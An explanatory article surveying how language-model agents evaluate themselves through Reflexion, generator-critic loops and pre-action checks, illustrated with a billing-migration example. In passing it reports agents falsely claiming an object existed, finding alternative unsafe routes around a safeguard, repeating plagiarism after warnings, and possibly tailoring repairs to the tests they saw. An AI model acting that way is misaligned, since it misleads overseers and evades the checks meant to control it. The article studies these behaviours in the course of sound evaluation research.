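# Reflexion, generator-critic and runtime self-critique: three ways language-model agents evaluate themselves

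## What it means for an agent to evaluate itself

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions, sees their results and continues until a task ends. Self-evaluation is the part of the system that judges the agent's own work, for example whether an answer is right, whether code does what the user asked for, or whether a command is safe to run. Builders generally place that judgment at one of three points. In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agent writes a lesson after a failed attempt and reads it during the next one. In a generator-critic arrangement, one model call produces an output and another reviews it before the system accepts it. In runtime self-critique, a model examines a proposed plan or action before it takes effect. All three use a model to assess text that a model wrote, which is why the literature often groups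 them under "reflection". However, they protect different things, and evidence that one works doesn't show that the others do.

### The agent loop

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code around it. The harness assembles the prompt, reads the model's reply, calls whatever tool the reply names (a shell, a database, a browser) and feeds the result back for the next round. A dangerous command in the reply is therefore only text until the harness executes it, so a check can run before then.

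The usual form of the loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate between a written thought, an action and the observation that the action returned. A thought only adds to the text that the model reads next, while an action reaches the environment. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later credited ReAct's gains to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action. Despite this dispute over why the prompt helped, the loop has stayed in use, and experimenters in 2026 still take a ReAct agent as the baseline to which they add a check.

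### One task, three moments

An engineer might ask a coding agent to repair a company's nightly billing job, which has begun to fail. The agent reads the error log and finds that one large customer's invoice total has exceeded the maximum value the database column can hold. The repair needs a code change and a database migration, a script that alters the structure of a database and converts its existing records. If the script converts the amounts wrongly, every customer's invoices will be wrong, and the company will need a backup to restore them.

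The agent's work can be judged at three points. The first is before anything has run, when the new code and the migration script are still drafts. A generator-critic arrangement works at this stage, with a reviewer reading the drafts. The second is when the agent proposes the command that will run the migration. Even if the script is sound, the command may be wrong, for example because it names the live database instead of the test copy, or because the billing job is writing to the same table at that hour. Runtime self-critique examines the proposed command while the harness holds it back. The third is after the attempt ends, when the job has crashed again or the tests show doubled invoices. The agent now knows that it failed and has a *trajectory*, the full record of its reasoning, actions and observations. Reflexion uses these to produce a lesson for another attempt. Because the lesson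 comes only after a failure, this approach does little harm on a test copy but cannot prevent the first attempt from damaging a live database.

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) criticise what they call retrospective reflection, in which an agent corrects an error after making it. Their main objection is that this is inadequate when the action cannot be undone, such as the accidental deletion of an important file. They also object that repeated trial and error consumes computation, and that a memory full of failed attempts and their fixes can interfere with later decisions.

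Judging early also has a weakness, because the model can't yet see the action's result. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), a study of planning for robots and other embodied systems, describes reflection before an action as operating "in imagination, not reality". The model may have plausible reasons to score an action highly, but the action then fails because of a physical constraint that nobody foresaw. Similarly, the billing agent's reviewer may reason correctly about every line of the migration and have no way of knowing that the server lacks the disk space to rewrite the table. Judging later can give the agent more evidence, but by then it can prevent less.

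### Four questions

The three arrangements differ in who evaluates, when they evaluate, what the evaluation protects, and what *signal* (the information on which the evaluator bases its judgment) it uses.

| | Reflexion | Generator-critic | Runtime self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates? | A test, program or model scores the attempt; a model writes the lesson | A second call, to the same model or to another | The acting model, or a reviewing model inside the system |
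| When? | After a failed attempt | After a draft, before acceptance | After a proposal, before it takes effect |
| What does it guard? | The next attempt | The output | The world outside the model |
| On what signal? | The trajectory and its outcome | The draft and the task, with test results or documents if the builder supplies them | The proposal, the trajectory so far and any written rules, but never the result of the proposed action |

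The three approaches differ least in the first row, since a builder can use the same model in every column. They differ mainly in the second and third rows. The fourth row matters most to someone deciding how far to trust a verdict.

### What "self" covers

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, found that researchers use "self-correction" in senses ranging from a strict one, in which a model refines its own responses by itself, to broad ones that include external tools and knowledge. For an agent, it helps to distinguish four evaluators.

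Self-evaluation is most literal when the same model reviews its own answer in the same conversation. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used three prompts, asking the model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again with the review in its context. The model may still have everything that led to its first answer in its context too.

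A builder can instead call the same model with a fresh prompt. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, includes such a baseline, called "self-reflection". The model first proposes a message or a tool call. It then receives a second prompt that assigns it the role of reviewer, includes the conversation history and the proposal, and requires it to approve or reject the proposal, with reasons. Because the same model does both jobs, any knowledge it lacks when writing the proposal is also missing during the review.

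When a different model does the evaluating, "self" refers to the whole system. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a harness, JevAct, that sends selected proposals to a separate model called Kev, which returns probabilities for fixed answers and generates no text. The developers note that the agent therefore does not judge its own proposals. This would disqualify JevAct as self-evaluation on the strict reading, but it qualifies on the broad reading because the check runs inside the agent's own loop, with no person or outside service involved.

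The fourth evaluator is a fixed program inside the system. JevAct also has one, which computes what the tool records can establish, such as dates, amounts and counts, and leaves Kev the questions that depend on reading the conversation. For the billing agent, such a program could refuse any migration command unless a recent backup exists. It would apply the rule the same way every time, but it would miss any problem its author had not written a check for.

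These differences affect what an experiment can show. Kamoi and colleagues point out that a test with two different models can show whether the final answers beat those of other methods, but not whether a model can improve its own answers. People building agents will mostly care about the quality of the final answers, but anyone asking what a model can do unaided needs to know whether it can improve its own. Published claims do not always make clear which question the experiment answered.

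### Names that vary between authors

Names are a poor guide to which arrangement a system uses. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list Reflexion among the methods that let agents critique and refine their plans before they act. Wang and colleagues class it as retrospective, along with Self-Refine, a method in which a model critiques and rewrites its own output. Each description has some basis, since a lesson from one attempt shapes the plan for the next. But Reflexion does not check each action before the agent takes it, as a literal reading of the first description would suggest. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), another survey, defines reflection as evaluating and revising planned actions, but then includes feedback on actions that the agent has already executed.

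The term "critic" is no more reliable. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the "Critic" approves or rejects every action that an "Actor" proposes, so it checks actions before they are taken rather than reviewing finished outputs. The "Self-Reflection Module" in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) combines a gate that validates each action immediately before it reaches the environment, a detector that looks for stalled progress after each step, and a critic that intervenes when progress has stalled. The closest phrase to "runtime self-critique" is "intrinsic self-critique", from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). There it means that a model goes through a complete plan action by action, verifies that each action's preconditions hold, and works out the state the action would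 produce.

"Runtime self-critique" has no settled definition. Here, a *pre-action check* is any check on a proposed plan or action before it takes effect, including a person clicking "approve". *Runtime self-critique* is a pre-action check that the agent system makes itself, through the acting model or a reviewing model inside the system. The billing agent's backup rule is a pre-action check, but it is not self-critique if a fixed program applies it without any model's judgment. JevAct combines the two.

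### Plan, action and finished trajectory

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on agent safety, offers a clearer way to sort checks by when they happen. In *pre-execution* verification, the system checks the whole plan before carrying out any of it. In *runtime* verification, it checks each action before executing it, or at most a few steps ahead. In *post-hoc* verification, it analyses the complete record after the task has ended.

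In the billing task, checks at different moments can catch different errors. Suppose the agent plans to alter the column, deploy the new code and rerun the job. A check of the whole plan can reveal that no step makes a backup. A check of the migration command alone could miss this, because the command may be correct as written. But it can reveal that the command names the wrong database, a detail the plan didn't include. Only the finished trajectory shows that the job ran twice and billed some customers double.

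Dantas and colleagues identify a limit to checking at each moment. Checking a full plan requires having one, and most of the pre-execution studies they reviewed assume a finite workflow that somebody specified in advance. A coding agent that decides its next step after reading the last error message has no such plan. Checking actions one at a time suits that agent but cannot cover actions it has not yet generated. Checking after the run is useful for audits and learning but cannot prevent harm during the run. Of the 38 studies, checking happens before execution in 15, at runtime in 8 and afterwards in 6; the other 9 have no defined moment for it.

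These categories do not match the three arrangements exactly. Reflexion belongs with post-hoc analysis. Runtime self-critique, as defined above, includes checks on both whole plans and single actions, so "runtime" has a broader meaning here than in the survey. The generator-critic arrangement fits least well, because whether its review is early or late depends on what happens to the output next. Dantas and colleagues classify Self-Refine as post-hoc verification because the critique follows the generation of the text. But if the text is a migration script that nobody has run, the same critique comes before the script has had any consequences.

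### Signals and error rates

An *external signal* comes from outside the model, such as a test result, an error message or a retrieved document. Huang and colleagues use the term *intrinsic self-correction* for a model revising its own answer without any such signal. To test it, they gave GPT-4 a sample of 200 grade-school math problems, and it solved 95.5% of them on the first try. Accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of reviewing its own answers and to 89.0% after two. In a separate condition, the experimenters used the correct answers to stop the loop whenever the model was already right, so the model didn't have to judge its own answers, and accuracy rose to 97.5%. These results come from a 2023 model and don't measure current ones, but they show how much the source of the signal can matter.

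Kamoi and colleagues call such an answer key "oracle" information and classify experiments that depend on it as unrealistic, since a deployed system would not have the answers. The billing agent's test suite is also an external signal, but it is realistic because the engineers can run it without knowing the right repair in advance.

A second model's opinion is a borderline case. Huang and colleagues count feedback from other models as external, but under the definition of a signal used here, it depends on the information behind the opinion. A reviewing model that only rereads the migration script has no external signal, unless it also reads something like the log of a trial run on a copy of the database.

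An evaluator can make two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs or actions that it approves. Suppose the billing agent proposes 50 database commands, of which 10 would do damage, and the evaluator approves 2 of those 10. Its miss rate is 20%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs or actions that the evaluator rejects. If it rejects 4 of the 40 harmless commands, that rate is 10%. Judging an evaluator requires both rates, because one that approves everything has no false alarms and one that rejects everything has no misses.

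Often a single setting affects both rates, so lowering one raises the other. When JevAct checks a proposed change to a record, it treats a requirement as violated only if Kev gives it a 5% or lower probability of being met. A higher cut-off would flag more of the bad changes and more of the good ones. JevAct also checks "hand-offs", in which the agent gives up and passes the customer to a human. In offline tests on airline tasks, that check flagged 26% of the hand-offs in episodes that the agent had otherwise solved. Since those episodes ended well, most of the flags were presumably false alarms, and the developers switched the check off for that set of tasks.

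A low miss rate does not guarantee a good result either. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that use tools to carry out transactions. The safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, a miss rate of 6%, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes to the goal. The finding comes from a single study and, as they say, needs independent replication.

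## Learning from a failed attempt with Reflexion

Reflexion lets an agent improve over repeated attempts at one task without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a less resource-intensive alternative to reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts to adjust the weights according to a numerical reward. A reward also carries little information. If an agent fails after thirty actions, a score of zero doesn't show which action caused the failure. A written lesson can name the action and suggest a different one.

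### The procedure

The method has three components. The *actor* is the agent that attempts the task, the *evaluator* scores the attempt, and the *self-reflection model* writes the lesson. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models, while the evaluator can be a model or an ordinary program. They work together as follows:

1. Start with an empty memory and the task in its initial state.
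2. The actor attempts the task, with the task description and any lessons from memory in its prompt. This produces a trajectory, τ.
3. The evaluator M turns the trajectory into a score, r = M(τ), which is often just "pass" or "fail".
4. If the evaluator accepts the attempt, or no attempts remain, stop.
5. Otherwise, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the existing memory, and writes a lesson.
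6. Add the lesson to memory. If memory now holds more than Ω lessons, drop the oldest.
7. Reset the task and return to step 2.

Shinn and colleagues usually set Ω between one and three, because models at the time could read only a limited amount of text. In most versions, the actor keeps only the lessons from earlier attempts. In the programming version, it also sees its previous code and the test results.

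### The mug and the desk lamp

One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores in which the agent types commands and reads the results. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp, in a bedroom with two desks, six drawers and six shelves.

In the first attempt, the agent searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, which held a mug and a desk lamp. It picked up the mug and overlooked the lamp. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp. It wrote in its reasoning that it had found one and tried twice to use it. Both times the simulation returned "Nothing happens", and the attempt failed.

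The agent then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that next time it would go there first. In the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp, completing the task in three commands.

Only part of this lesson was right. The agent took the mug first in the second attempt too and still succeeded, so the order of the search was not the problem. The useful part was the lamp's location, which helped only because the reset had put every object back in the same place. The lesson left out the agent's actual mistake, which was claiming that a desk had a lamp when it did not. Success after a lesson is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

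### How the agent finds out that it failed

The self-reflection model runs only if the evaluator reports a failure. Shinn and colleagues used four kinds of evaluator, which rely on very different signals.

| Evaluator | Task | What it checks | Lessons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | HotPotQA, questions about Wikipedia articles | Whether the answer equals the known answer | 3 |
| Fixed rule | ALFWorld | Whether the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or takes more than 30 actions | 3 |
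| A model's verdict | ALFWorld | Whether a model classifies the trajectory as a failure | 3 |
| Self-written tests | Programming | Whether the code passes up to six unit tests that the model wrote itself | 1 |

The fixed rule needs no knowledge of the solution. It catches an agent that keeps repeating itself, but it would miss one that quickly and confidently did the wrong thing. This limitation matters less in ALFWorld because the simulation reports when a task is complete.

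In programming tasks, the model writes its own tests from the problem description, and Reflexion discards those that are not valid code and runs a sample of the rest. This shows what the program actually does, but the expected results come from the model. If it has misunderstood the problem, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the program.

### The results of 2023

The original results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period. In ALFWorld, the Reflexion agent with the fixed rule completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive trials. The baseline agent also restarted whenever the rule fired, but it didn't write a lesson. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, and Shinn and colleagues reported a 22-percentage-point advantage for Reflexion.

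The programming experiments compared GPT-4's first answer with the answer Reflexion finally submitted. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, and Rust translations of both.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Share of passing programs that were wrong | Share of failing programs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
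| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

MBPP in Python is the one benchmark where the score fell. Shinn and colleagues explain this by the self-written tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval, and when a wrong program passes, the agent submits it and stops. (The miss rate would be a different figure, the share of all wrong programs that passed.)

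This explanation is probably incomplete. If a wrong first draft passes the tests, the result is no worse than GPT-4 alone would have produced. To fall below that level, the agent must have replaced programs that already worked. This could happen because 59% of the MBPP Python programs that failed the tests were correct, as the last column shows. Shinn and colleagues consider such false alarms less harmful than false passes, because the agent can notice that the test is at fault and keep its code. But it may instead rewrite correct code, and a faulty test suite can then accept the wrong replacement. MBPP in Rust had about as many false passes and still gained 4.5 points, so false passes alone do not determine the outcome.

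Shinn and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, the score fell to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its program was already right and kept editing it. With tests but no written reflection, the score stayed at 60%, because the tests exposed errors but the agent's repairs did not address them. With both, it rose to 68%. Each eight-point change is a difference of four of the 50 programs, so the experiment suggests that the two parts depend on each other but does not measure the effect precisely.

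Reflexion brought no clear gain in two further experiments. The first used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent must find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its lessons were unhelpful. They concluded that Reflexion works poorly when a task demands a wide variety of approaches. In the second experiment, a weaker model, StarChat-beta, solved an average of 26% of HumanEval problems over eight runs, both with and without Reflexion.

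### What the answer key contributed

A serious objection to the HotPotQA experiment is that the system checked each answer against the known answer and let the agent try again only if its answer was wrong. The agent could therefore never replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and it got several guesses at the questions it had missed. Huang and colleagues showed how much this help can matter in a test with GPT-4, where the answer key raised accuracy and review without it lowered accuracy.

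Shinn and colleagues partly addressed the objection that retrying alone explains the gain by giving the baseline agents the same chance to retry. They report that those agents never solved a question on a later attempt after failing it on the first. If this holds generally, the gain must come from the lessons.

The benefit of lessons did not hold in a later experiment. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o mini on 100 HotPotQA questions, allowing five attempts at each. Without any memory, the agent's score rose from 36% on the first attempt to 50% by the last. With its lessons available on every retry, it reached 49%. In ALFWorld, with six attempts, the agent solved 76.1% of the tasks with lessons and 74.6% without, a difference of two tasks out of 134.

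Shinn and colleagues used a different model, so this doesn't show that their figures were wrong. But it means the HotPotQA results aren't good evidence that lessons help, since a plain retry with an answer key can produce a similar gain. The objection applies less to the programming results, because there the agent decided when to stop by running tests it had written itself, and the known solutions served only to score the final submission.

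### When an agent can afford to fail

Reflexion requires that the task can be reset, that a failed attempt does tolerable harm, and that something detects the failure. The billing agent can meet all three conditions on a test copy of the database, but on the live database it can't meet the first two. Detection can fail on either one. If the migration rounds every amount to whole dollars and the job finishes without an error, an evaluator that only looks for crashes will report success, and the agent will write no lesson.

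Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, adapted Reflexion to a setting without resets. Their agent controls household devices, and its evaluator checks for repeated errors and confused reasoning after every action. If it finds a problem, the agent writes a lesson and continues from the current state of the house. On 250 commands involving several devices, five of the six models scored lower with this version than when they answered once with no agent loop. The lessons were probably not the main cause, because an ordinary ReAct loop lowered the scores of the same five models, and adding lessons to it changed the results by about one point at most. On 25 cases of recovery from faults such as power failures, three models did better than with a single answer and three did worse, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which method was better.

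For unsafe actions, the second precondition is the hardest to meet. An agent asked to "clean up the system" might issue a command that deletes every file on the machine, and it should learn to avoid this without actually deleting the files. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a simulator. GPT-4o is given a set of tools and a type of harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss, and writes a user request that could lead to that harm. The agent then works on the request while another GPT-4o call simulates the environment, making up the tools' responses. An evaluator, also GPT-4o, judges each action, and the run stops at the first unsafe one.

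The system saves the history up to that point so that it can return to the dangerous moment repeatedly. The agent proposes an action there. If the evaluator judges it unsafe, a "reflector" model explains why, and the agent tries again until the evaluator approves or the tries run out. Unlike in Reflexion, the retry starts at the dangerous step rather than at the beginning of the task, and the lesson is temporary. Zhou and colleagues keep only the situation and the safe action, then fine-tune the agent's model on these pairs, training it further so that its weights change.

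Zhou and colleagues tested four open models on 50 risky situations adapted from ToolEmu, an existing safety benchmark. The models chose a safe action in 20% to 36% of the situations before training and 58% to 78% afterwards. On 32 cases that annotators had collected from real terminal commands, the rate of safe actions rose from 28–47% to 59–72%. The models also completed more of their tasks, so they had not become safer by refusing to act. Zhou and colleagues compared the training with only prompting a model to reflect before each action. In the ToolEmu situations, prompting raised the rate of safe actions from 20% to 44% for Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it from 34.7% to 26% for GPT-4o.

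Detection is the weakest part of this arrangement. Zhou and colleagues used Cohen's κ to measure how well their evaluator agreed with human annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For safety, κ was 0.51 between the evaluator and the annotators, and 0.63 among the annotators. The evaluator therefore probably approved some actions that people would call unsafe, and the training would have taught the model to take them.

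### Lessons against a plain retry

The 2026 experiments are stricter than the original ones because they test whether a written lesson helps an agent more than simply trying again. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent will sometimes succeed just by retrying, and a lesson is worth writing only if it raises that success rate.

Bai and colleagues compared Reflexion with plain retries on MiniWoB, a set of small tasks in a web browser, and on WebShop, using three inexpensive models and up to six attempts per task. Both methods started from the same first attempt and differed only in the retries. Reflexion solved more tasks than plain retries in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Its largest gain was on WebShop, where the original Reflexion agent had failed to improve. GPT-5.4 nano solved 55% of the WebShop tasks with Reflexion and 39% with plain retries,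 with a 95% interval for the gain of 8 to 25 points. But GLM-4.7-FlashX did worse with Reflexion on both benchmarks, solving 46% of the WebShop tasks compared with 50% with plain retries.

A lesson can hurt the agent by narrowing its search. In one WebShop task, the agent kept its account of the first failure through all six attempts and never succeeded, while the agent with no memory looked at a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. In Bai and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, only the agent with lessons solved 15 of the tasks, and only the agent without them solved 13 others. When they hid the lessons on a random quarter of its retries, the agent solved 81.3% of the tasks, more than when it always or never had them.

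They then built a scheduler, VEX², to make this choice deliberately. After each failure, a model lists alternative plans, divides the remaining attempts among them and advises the actor on which to try next. VEX² beat a plain retry by 1.6 to 17 points in all six combinations, although the intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX include zero.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, studied a task closer to the billing agent's. They had GPT-5.4 mini try to fix 75 real bugs in Python projects, collected 181 failed attempts, and retried each failure under several conditions. A plain retry fixed 29.8% of them. A retry with a written lesson fixed 37.2%, and one with the transcript of the failed attempt, shortened but not summarised, fixed 39.2%. The interval for the lesson's advantage over a plain retry runs from −2.3 to +17.4 points, so the study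 can't rule out that the lesson makes no difference. The study also found no sign that a lesson works better than the transcript, and writing the lesson takes an extra model call.

In this study, the memory seems mostly to have made the agent more likely to attempt a repair. The agent finished without editing any source file in 31% of plain retries, 18% of retries with a lesson and 14% of retries with the transcript. Among retries that edited a file changed in the real fix, success rates were similar, at 44% for a plain retry, 47% with a lesson and 46% with the transcript. Telling the agent only that its last attempt had failed produced no significant change, so the content of the record probably matters too.

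Ye and colleagues also ran each project's full test suite on the successful repairs. Of the repairs made with the transcript, 11 of 71 failed other tests that the correct fix passes, compared with 3 of 67 for the lesson and 3 of 54 for the plain retry, possibly because an agent that has seen detailed test output aims its repair at those tests. They ran this check after seeing the main results and the counts are small, so they treat the result as a hypothesis. It still gives builders a good reason to judge a retry on more tests than the agent has seen.

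### Wrong and stale lessons

Reflexion relies on the agent to diagnose its own failures. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined what happens when it can't, using logs of a Reflexion agent that ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in ALFWorld. They found that in 16 of the 50 tasks where the agent wrote any lessons, at least half of the later lessons were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 lessons from those 16 tasks mentioned the object that the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. Every attempt began with the correct instructions, but all 14 lessons were about a tomato and a microwave.

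Another of these tasks also asked the agent to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent spent its first three attempts following a search route for a different room. A lesson about where things are can stop being correct before the agent next reads it. The billing agent could make the same mistake if it noted which column was too narrow and then read the note after a colleague had widened that column.

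To find out whether the lessons caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with the memory wiped before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try, where it had needed seven and eight tries with its lessons, but still failed the other 14. Bad lessons were clearly to blame in two cases, and Dixit and colleagues attribute the rest to the model's limited ability. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, always named the right object in its lessons but also solved only two of the 16.

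They trace the problem to feedback that says only "pass" or "fail", which leaves the model to guess the cause. They wrote a program that searches the trajectory for repeated actions and commands that had no effect, and adds these to the prompt for the next lesson. The share of lessons that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks, including the one with the misplaced search route. The same approach brought no net gain on four HumanEval problems, of which the agent solved two before and two after. It failed one that it had previously solved, and solved a different one on its first attempt, before writing any lesson.

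A partly correct diagnosis may be no better than none. *BenchTrace* (2026) divides a reflection into detecting that something failed, locating the step where it went wrong and explaining the cause. Agents avoided the failure significantly more often only when all three were right. Locating the step correctly did not help by itself, and may even mislead the agent without a correct explanation. Ye and colleagues found something similar in code repair, where 37.6% of retries succeeded when the lesson listed a correct file as its first suspect, compared with 34.8% when it did not.

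Models can also write a plausible critique and then make the same mistake. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task with explicit rules. After reflecting on a failure, they repeated the same type of failure in about 85% of cases. Some plagiarised again immediately after a warning about plagiarism.

A wrong lesson does more harm the longer the agent keeps it. Reflexion's memory holds at most a few lessons and serves a single task, which limits the damage. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that in an agent that runs for weeks, one false lesson could influence thousands of decisions. The lesson could also go uncorrected, since an agent that believes a method never works will not try it again. One remedy in the survey is to require evidence for each lesson. For instance, the agent must cite three specific occasions on which a service failed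 before it can record that the service is unreliable.

### From written lessons to trained behaviour

ExpeL, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, extends the idea from one task to many. The agent collects trajectories from a range of tasks, and a model distils them into general rules in plain language. The agent reads these rules and similar trajectories when it starts a new task, so it doesn't have to fail at the task before learning anything about it. However, Dixit and colleagues point out that a false rule becomes entrenched once the model has voted for it twice, and that the agent then applies it to every task.

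*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Reflexion and ExpeL with the plain model they were built on, Qwen3-8B, across five benchmarks of tool use. On VitaBench, which has the longest tasks, the plain model scored 11.4%, ExpeL 7.3% and Reflexion 6.8%. About three quarters of Reflexion's drop came from one of the benchmark's four areas, in-store services. Reflexion beat the plain model on all four of the other benchmarks, and ExpeL beat it on two. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer service, Reflexion scored 34.5% and the plain model 26.2%.

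Dong and colleagues suggest that when the model writes the critique, it still misunderstands the situation in the same way as when it failed. If a tool returns a wrong result in the correct format, nothing in the record contradicts the failed plan, and the critique tends to repeat it. The VitaBench scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

Their own method trains the lessons into the weights. They built 557 simulated environments and injected tool errors modelled on real ones. Nine models attempted the tasks, and an analysing model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules. During training, Qwen3-8B has the relevant rule in its prompt while it works out how to recover from an error. The system keeps only the recoveries that a checking program confirms, deletes the rule from the prompt, and trains the model to recover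 without it, first on these examples and then with reinforcement learning. The finished agent needs no written lessons, or extra model calls to produce them.

The trained agent scored 17.5% on VitaBench and averaged 58.6% over the five benchmarks, compared with averages of 40.2% for the plain model and 44.7% for Reflexion. Reflexion involves no training, so EnvScaler is a fairer comparison. Other researchers had trained this version of Qwen3-8B in simulated environments without the recovery rules, and Dong and colleagues reused its reinforcement-learning tasks. EnvScaler averaged 50.9%, 7.7 points below their agent, but on VitaBench, which has the longest tasks, it scored 15.8%, only 1.7 points below.

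## Having a critic review each output

In a generator-critic arrangement, the critic looks for faults in a draft while the system can still correct it, whereas a lesson drawn from a failed attempt can help only later attempts. Each round of criticism and revision adds at least two model calls, so a builder needs to know whether the critic improves the output more than using the same calls to produce more drafts would.

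### The loop

1. The generator receives the task and writes a draft.
2. The critic receives the task, the draft and a list of criteria. It may also run tools, such as a test suite or a web search. It then reports any faults.
3. If the critic finds no fault, or another stopping rule applies, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, a reviser receives the task, the draft and the critique, and writes a new draft.
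5. The new draft goes back to the critic at step 2.

Suppose the billing agent decides to store invoice totals in dollars instead of whole numbers of cents, in a column with room for larger amounts. It drafts this migration for PostgreSQL, a widely used database:

```
ALTER TABLE invoices
  ALTER COLUMN total TYPE numeric(14,2) USING total / 100;
```

Suppose an agent writes a PostgreSQL script that converts invoices from cents to dollars by dividing `total` by 100. A useful critique would point out that `total` holds integers and that PostgreSQL drops the remainder when it divides one integer by another, so an invoice for 1999 cents would become $19.00. It would tell the agent to divide by 100.0 and check that the invoices still add up to the same amount. This critique identifies the faulty expression, gives an example that anyone can verify and proposes a repair.

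A harmful critique can look as careful as a useful one. For example, a critic might recommend that the script set negative totals to zero because they are invalid on an invoice, when this company records refunds as negative totals. A reviser that followed the advice would erase every refund, and the script would still run without an error. The critic could have avoided the mistake by reading the code that issues refunds, but it was given only the draft.

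### Choices in the design

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, treat the source of the feedback (the same model, another model or a tool) and the stopping rule as critical choices. Using the same model is simplest, but it shares the generator's errors and may favour its own writing.

What the critic should see depends on the task. The refund example shows how too little context can cause problems, but too much can bias the critic. If it has read every earlier draft and its own comments on them, it may rate a new draft highly for following its advice, whether or not the result is better.

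The critic's criteria can be open or specific. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a method that gives the critic access to tools, uses a prompt with an open question about what is wrong with the answer and a few worked examples. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026), a commercial team's system for reviewing model outputs, scores each output from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability. The harness can apply a threshold to a score automatically, but revision also requires feedback on what to change, so RAIL Guard's more thorough mode explains each score.

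The generator usually revises its own output because it already has the context of the task. A separate model may follow the critique more faithfully but lose more of what was good in the draft. When RAIL Guard's own safety-tuned model rewrote outputs, 96.9% of them reached the passing score, but their average usefulness, as rated by another model on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.70 to 3.65. When the original model did the rewriting, 60.3% passed and usefulness did not fall.

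A critic's usefulness also depends on which output it reviews. *HeurekaBench* (2026) tested a critic in two positions in Biomni, an agent for biomedical research. Feedback on the finished analysis could improve poor responses, while feedback on the initial plan could disrupt the agent's reasoning. The size of both effects depended on the underlying model.

The remaining choice is when to stop, and each of the common rules has its own weakness.

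| Stop when | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The critic finds no fault | Self-Refine stops when the model declares its output correct | A lenient critic stops at once, and a fussy one may never stop |
| A test passes | The migration preserves the sum of all invoices | The test may not cover the fault |
| The output stops changing | CRITIC stops when two corrections in a row leave the answer the same | A wrong answer can be stable |
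| A fixed number of rounds has passed | Mirzaei's Self-Refine experiment ran three | The loop may keep editing a good draft |

Huang and Zhou call a loop "generator-critic" only when it ends on a judgment of quality. If it continues until a test or other deterministic check passes, they call it a "self-heal loop". The distinction is useful because a passed test is stronger evidence than a critic's approval, though many systems combine the two. Both kinds of loop need a limit on rounds. CRITIC's published algorithm returns the last revision unchecked when it reaches that limit, so a builder who wants every accepted output reviewed has to add a final check or send the output to a person.

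### One model in every role

Self-Refine, published in 2023, is the simplest version. It needs no training or tools, only a different prompt for each of the model's three roles. The paper reports gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over the first answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a range of tasks, and up to 13 points when a code model wrote programs.

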